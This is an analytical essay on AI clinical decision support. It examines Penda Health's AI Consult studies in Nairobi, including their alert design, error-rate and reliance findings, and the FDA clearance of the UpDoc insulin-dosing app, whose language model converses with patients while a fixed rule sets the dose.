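Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors but diagnose and prescribe on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' work. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, a language model reviews the record so far and rates it green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

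AI Consult's colours resemble flags, but the model also gives a reason and an action for the clinician to consider. The tool therefore restricts when clinicians see advice more than what the advice contains. Clinicians have usually entered a diagnosis or treatment before the model comments on it, so the design is largely decide-first.

An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. A clinician who has overlooked something has no reason to request feedback, as was also the case with the mammography scores shown on request.

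In early 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 without knowing who had used the tool. The model also ran during the comparison group's visits without showing clinicians its output, so the last two columns of the table include visits from both groups.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Error rate when the final colour was green | Error rate when the final colour was red |
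|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 10% | 30.7% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 13% | 33.6% | 68.1% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 4.3% in the group without it still felt unwell, but this difference was not significant. Some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care, because the reviewers judged care from the records and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

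The green column matters most for omission errors. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of the visits that ended green and a treatment error in a third. Reviewers often disagreed with one another, so these rates are uncertain, but a green tick is clearly weak evidence that the care was right. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, so they were evidently treating the absence of an alert as information. Comparing the two groups' visits that were green at the first check would help show whether the tick makes clinicians less careful.

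At first, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda's managers then coached them and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. However, a clinician who rightly overrules an alert also leaves it unresolved, so comparing clinicians by this rate penalises good judgement as well as neglect. This could make them afraid to overrule the tool, the same fear McLaughlin and Spiess describe in judges.

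### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A later trial followed patients' health more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

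Expert reviewers of the records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Better records may not have led to healthier patients, or treatment failure may have been too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a benefit that a two-week follow-up could easily miss. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the tool's help, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

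The trial also came close to measuring reliance. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Most of the unjustified responses were probably underreliance. Even if all 82 neutral or poor alerts led to an unjustified response, the other 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the experts approved of. Sound alerts outnumbered unsound ones by about 22 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally serious, removing the suggested action would therefore break even only if it cut the error rate on unsound alerts by about 22 percentage points for every point it added on sound ones.

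The review provides less evidence on overreliance. Forty-two poor alerts are too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians accept bad advice, and the experts reviewed only red alerts, so they could not count problems the model missed. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on such a tool for years may lose skills. But in the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning from it, at least over a few months.

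### Conversation around a fixed dose rule

UpDoc, a diabetes app, gives patients an instruction that its language model doesn't decide. The model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. FDA (2025) cleared the app for sale in the United States on 23 December, and the company announced the clearance the following June, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

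According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health professional chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The professional also sets instructions for blood sugar that is too high or too low but not yet an emergency. The patient, an adult with type 2 diabetes, reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The app applies the professional's rule and tells the patient how much insulin to take.

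For the patient, this is a command. Innolitics reports that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the high-risk end of its scale, consistent with the paper's position that an output's substance determines how directive it is. But a professional chose the rule behind the command in advance, and engineers can test that rule exhaustively, much as TCAS II's developers tested its collision warnings. A fixed rule gives the same dose for the same readings, which a language model may not do.

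The language model can still cause a wrong dose if it records the conversation incorrectly. Suppose a professional's rule is to add two units of insulin when the average of the last three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL, and to subtract four when any of them is below 70. A patient's readings are 118, 112 and 62, so the dose should fall by four units. If the model records 62 as 162, the average becomes 131 and the app applies the rule correctly but raises the dose, even though the patient's blood sugar is too low. Asking the patient to confirm each number would catch many such mistakes, and the app can also take readings directly from a glucose meter.

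The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was similar enough to an existing insulin-dosing system, and the summary lists no clinical studies. The company supplied software tests and studies showing that patients and professionals could operate the app safely. Studies of this kind can show whether people misread a screen, but the summary does not report whether patients would question a wrong dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces the product to a Stanford trial, ended in December 2022, of a voice-based system for managing insulin. The trial tested an earlier system, so it does not show how today's app behaves when it mishears someone.

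The company may make certain changes without a new application, such as adding languages or new ways to enter data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic. Any imported reading must exactly match the value a patient would have typed. The conversation is harder to constrain because a patient can ask the app about anything. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper proposes testing whether medical chatbots stay within their permitted role when users plead with them or try to trick them. It also lists automation bias as something developers should examine. A test for automation bias in UpDoc could have the app recommend an obviously excessive dose and count how many patients question it before they inject.
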